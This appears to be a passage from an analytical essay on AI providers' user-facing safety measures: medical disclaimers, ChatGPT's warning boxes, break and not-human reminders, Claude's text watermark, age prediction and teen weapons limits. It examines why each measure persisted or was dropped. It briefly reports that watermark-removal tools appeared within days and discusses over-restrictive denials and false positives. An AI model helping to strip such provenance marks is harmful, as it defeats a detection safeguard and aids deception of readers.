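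The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate also fell among OpenAI's own models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5, so the later addition of other companies' models doesn't fully explain the decline.

For medical images, the paper reports a similar fall in disclaimers, from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Its results for individual models don't fit the 2025 figure. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

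These figures may overstate what patients lost. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful than a statement about the model's qualifications. They also tested the models through the API, so they would have missed any notice an app displays around the answer.

The early disclaimers were also poorly targeted. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake could poison someone. Sharma and colleagues consider disclaimers essential, but they didn't test whether patients who see one act differently, so we don't yet know whether these disclaimers are merely cosmetic.

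There was no known protest against medical disclaimers. Models that were better at diagnosing images tended to add fewer of them (a correlation of −0.64), so companies may have thought the warnings less necessary. Training on users' preferences could also have made them less common without anybody deciding to drop them. In Pasch's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, ethical disclaimers made an answer somewhat less likely to win, and medical ones may do the same.

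### ChatGPT's orange boxes

Until February 2025, ChatGPT sometimes attached an orange box to a user's prompt to warn that it might break OpenAI's content policy. Laurentia Romaniuk, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, said the company removed the boxes to reduce "gratuitous/unexplainable denials", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI removes certain content warnings from ChatGPT*. ChatGPT still refused certain requests, and the policy didn't change.

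In the preceding months, Reddit users had reported flags on messages about mental health, erotica and fictional violence, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Removes Content Warnings from ChatGPT*. Complaints therefore probably contributed to the removal of a measure that caused users almost no trouble beyond irritation.

No one knows whether the boxes prevented any harm. A warning might have made someone with bad intentions reconsider, but a warning on a message about depression might have discouraged a person who needed to talk.

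Joanne Jang of OpenAI then asked users whether ChatGPT had ever refused them for no good reason, or for reasons they disagreed with, according to The Roznama's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025).

### Reminders to take a break, and that the chatbot isn't human

In 2025, after reports of severe harm, OpenAI made ChatGPT suggest taking a break during very long sessions. The suggestion is unlikely to annoy users much because they can carry on. There seem to be no public figures on whether people who see it stop sooner, or whether those who stop are better off. OpenAI could find out fairly easily with an A/B test.

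Reminders that a chatbot isn't human have stronger support because New York and California require them, but they are also the measure with the strongest evidence of being cosmetic. In the trial described earlier, a permanent label saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on how people responded to its advice. That trial involved only one conversation about a personal conflict, though, and a reminder that interrupts a months-long relationship with a companion chatbot could have a larger effect, for better or worse.

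Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo fear that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot would make things worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, published in February 2026. Studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken.

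Telling someone that a chatbot isn't a person could also make them feel lonelier if it is their only source of comfort. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that, in the most extreme case, a person might think of suicide as a way to join the companion in its own reality. They mention a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's paper is an opinion piece, and they didn't test any reminders. They want research on when to send reminders and when not to, because a notice that distresses a lonely person may be harmless in a lighter conversation. An opinion article in Undark (2025) called for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, where Laestadius and Campos-Castillo see the most danger. New York's rule requires a reminder at least every three hours, whatever the conversation is about.

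### A watermark that readers can't see

On August 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. A language model often has several equally good next words, such as "overcast" or "grey" for a cold day, and normally uses a random number to choose between them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a watermarked model uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the key.

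Suppose a passage contains 200 free choices between two equally good words. Human writing would match the key about 100 times, give or take about 7, and untouched Claude text would match all 200 times. If an editor left only 80 of the original choices in place, the passage would still match about 140 times, far too many for chance. Detection works less well on short messages, because about one in 1,000 human texts with only 10 free choices would match every time by luck.

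The watermark has no visible drawback. Google DeepMind, which developed the method, tried it on some of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant change in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The mark also contains nothing that identifies the user.

People were angry anyway. In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) objected that a writing tool shouldn't sacrifice any quality to leave hidden clues. Within the week, dozens of people on X said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. One of them, who worked in public policy, worried that the mark would remain in original writing that Claude had only translated or spell-checked. Anthropic told Business Insider it had seen no rise in cancellations.

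In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), the law professor Lilian Edwards describes similar fears among small businesses and novelists. A novelist who used Claude to tidy a chapter might lose readers who took the watermark as proof that a machine wrote the book. The watermark's drawback is therefore that it exposes people who would rather not reveal their use of AI, including some who have done nothing wrong.

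Some users found a way to keep using Claude without the watermark. Developers released removal tools within days, and one passed 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stars are closer to bookmarks than to a count of users. Like the drivers who disconnected their seat-belt interlocks, people who remove the watermark don't need to complain or leave.

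Anthropic kept the watermark and, by early December, had extended it to nearly all Claude models, including ones released before the announcement, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

The main reason is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make AI-generated text detectable by machine. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* points out that this article is binding, although the code of practice Anthropic signed is voluntary. Users argued that Anthropic had gone further than the law requires, because the law exempts AI that only assists with standard editing. Edwards replies that the exemption lets providers leave such text unmarked but doesn't forbid marking it.

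OpenAI faced the same choice without a law. According to Search Engine Journal, internal documents described its text watermark as 99.9% effective, although rewording the text with another AI model could defeat it. In April 2023, the company surveyed people worldwide and found that they supported a tool to detect AI text by four to one. But nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, in Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Willison (2024). The prospect of a backlash helped persuade OpenAI to shelve the watermark before launch.

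The users' threat to switch depended on a rival without a watermark. A rule that covers every provider weakens that threat, much as NHTSA's interlock rule left drivers no unregulated new car to buy. ChatGPT's text was still unmarked in August 2026, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*, so the threat was only partly weakened. Providers had until December 2 to mark the output of older systems.

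None of this shows that the watermark protects anyone. Anthropic initially said it would soon offer a detection service, but by December only approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers, could use it. An ordinary reader still can't check a suspicious email for the watermark. Edwards doubts that such labels do much, because honest people will leave them in and unscrupulous people will remove them. That prediction is reasonable, but a fair test of it would compare how often AI text deceives people with and without a working detector.

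### Guessing who is under 18

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 and, if so, applies extra restrictions. When the estimate is uncertain or there isn't enough information, the system treats the user as a minor, according to an OpenAI statement on the website Better Internet for Kids. Adults wrongly classified as minors can appeal by confirming their age through Persona, a verification company.

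Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October 2026 announcement about teenagers gave no figures on how many people the system wrongly restricts. If ChatGPT has 700 million adult users a week and the system misjudges just 1% of them, 7 million adults get the teenage version. Adults it misjudges have to give another company evidence of their age to get the adult version back.

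Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI strengthened its system for identifying teenagers, so that it keeps checking new signals and can move a user into the teenage version later. Complaints alone should have pushed the company to let more minors through, because the people who object are adults mistaken for teenagers.

Litigation is the most likely reason the strict measures stayed. OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits when it promised in December 2025 to put teenagers' safety first, even where that conflicted with other goals, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*. In August 2026, it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls and stronger protections.

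The appeal process probably also helps the age checks survive, since adults who confirm their age have little reason to complain, like specialists with trusted access to Claude. But it doesn't help adults who don't trust Persona with their details. OpenAI had also planned to offer verified adults erotic conversations, and it kept the age checks after shelving that plan.

It is less clear how much the system protects teenagers. The version that OpenAI considered for its adult mode let about 12% of minors through, and no published study shows whether the restrictions reduce harm to the minors who do get them.

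### Weapons questions that look harmless

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse. The limit applies even when a question looks harmless and the teenager has shown no sign of violent intent.

This rule produces false positives by design, as Fable 5's safety margin did. A 16-year-old who hunts with a parent might not get help maintaining a rifle, and one writing a burglary story might not learn how the alarm works. An adult whom the age system mistakes for a minor would face the same restriction. OpenAI is withholding some help from many ordinary teenagers to make a rare attack less likely, though the few who plan one can look for help elsewhere.

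OpenAI accepted a similar drawback for adults. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even when the details are on other websites, and won't reconstruct how attackers got their weapons. These limits apply to historians too, whatever their reasons for asking. If someone seems to be fixating on violence, ChatGPT can end the conversation, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such conversations.

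A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle links the changes to growing scrutiny of the risks to young users and of companies' role in detecting threats. OpenAI said publicly that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Regular reports could give managers a number to watch besides complaints, although a count of referrals doesn't show how many prevented violence.

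These limits are too new to have faced much customer backlash. OpenAI planned to introduce them over the following weeks, so many teenagers may only just have encountered them. Teenagers are also poorly placed to oppose the limits, since presumably few of them pay for ChatGPT and their parents would have little sympathy for complaints about restricted access to weapons information.

### What kept each measure in place

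| Measure | Burden on users | Evidence that it protects | What happened | Likely main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical disclaimers | Very low | No test of patients' behaviour | Nearly gone from text answers by 2025 | None known |
| ChatGPT's orange boxes | Low | No public data | Removed in February 2025 | None known |
| Break reminders | Very low | No public data | No announced removal | Reports of severe harm |
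| Not-human reminders | Low for most, perhaps high for lonely users | A fixed label had no detectable effect | Required in two states | Law |
| Claude's text watermark | Invisible, but can expose AI use | No test of whether it reduces deception | Extended to nearly all models | Law |
| Age prediction | High for misjudged adults | Some minors missed, effect on harm unknown | Strengthened | Lawsuits |
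| Weapons limits for teenagers | High for some harmless questions | Too new to judge | Being introduced | Lawsuits and public scrutiny |

How much a measure burdens users is a poor predictor of whether it survives. OpenAI removed its orange boxes, which were a small burden, but kept an age system that can be a large one for adults. Outside pressure is a better predictor, and it also explains Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers. It doesn't explain every case. No known law requires Fable 5's remaining block on professional biology research, and Anthropic seems to have kept it because of its own tests.

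The measures that disappeared even though they barely inconvenienced customers still fit one part of the original worry. If nothing outside the company protects a measure, slight irritation may be enough for the company to drop it, however much good it does. But there is little support for the idea that cosmetic measures survive, because the only measure here with evidence of having no effect is the not-human label, and lawmakers are keeping it in place.

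Anthropic's watermark may eventually provide a cleaner test of the effect of customer backlash. The company applies it worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region, and it is still considering other approaches. If it finds a way to do so and drops the watermark in regions outside Europe, which have fewer laws requiring it, customers will have got what they wanted where the law allowed it, as Replika's customers did outside Italy.
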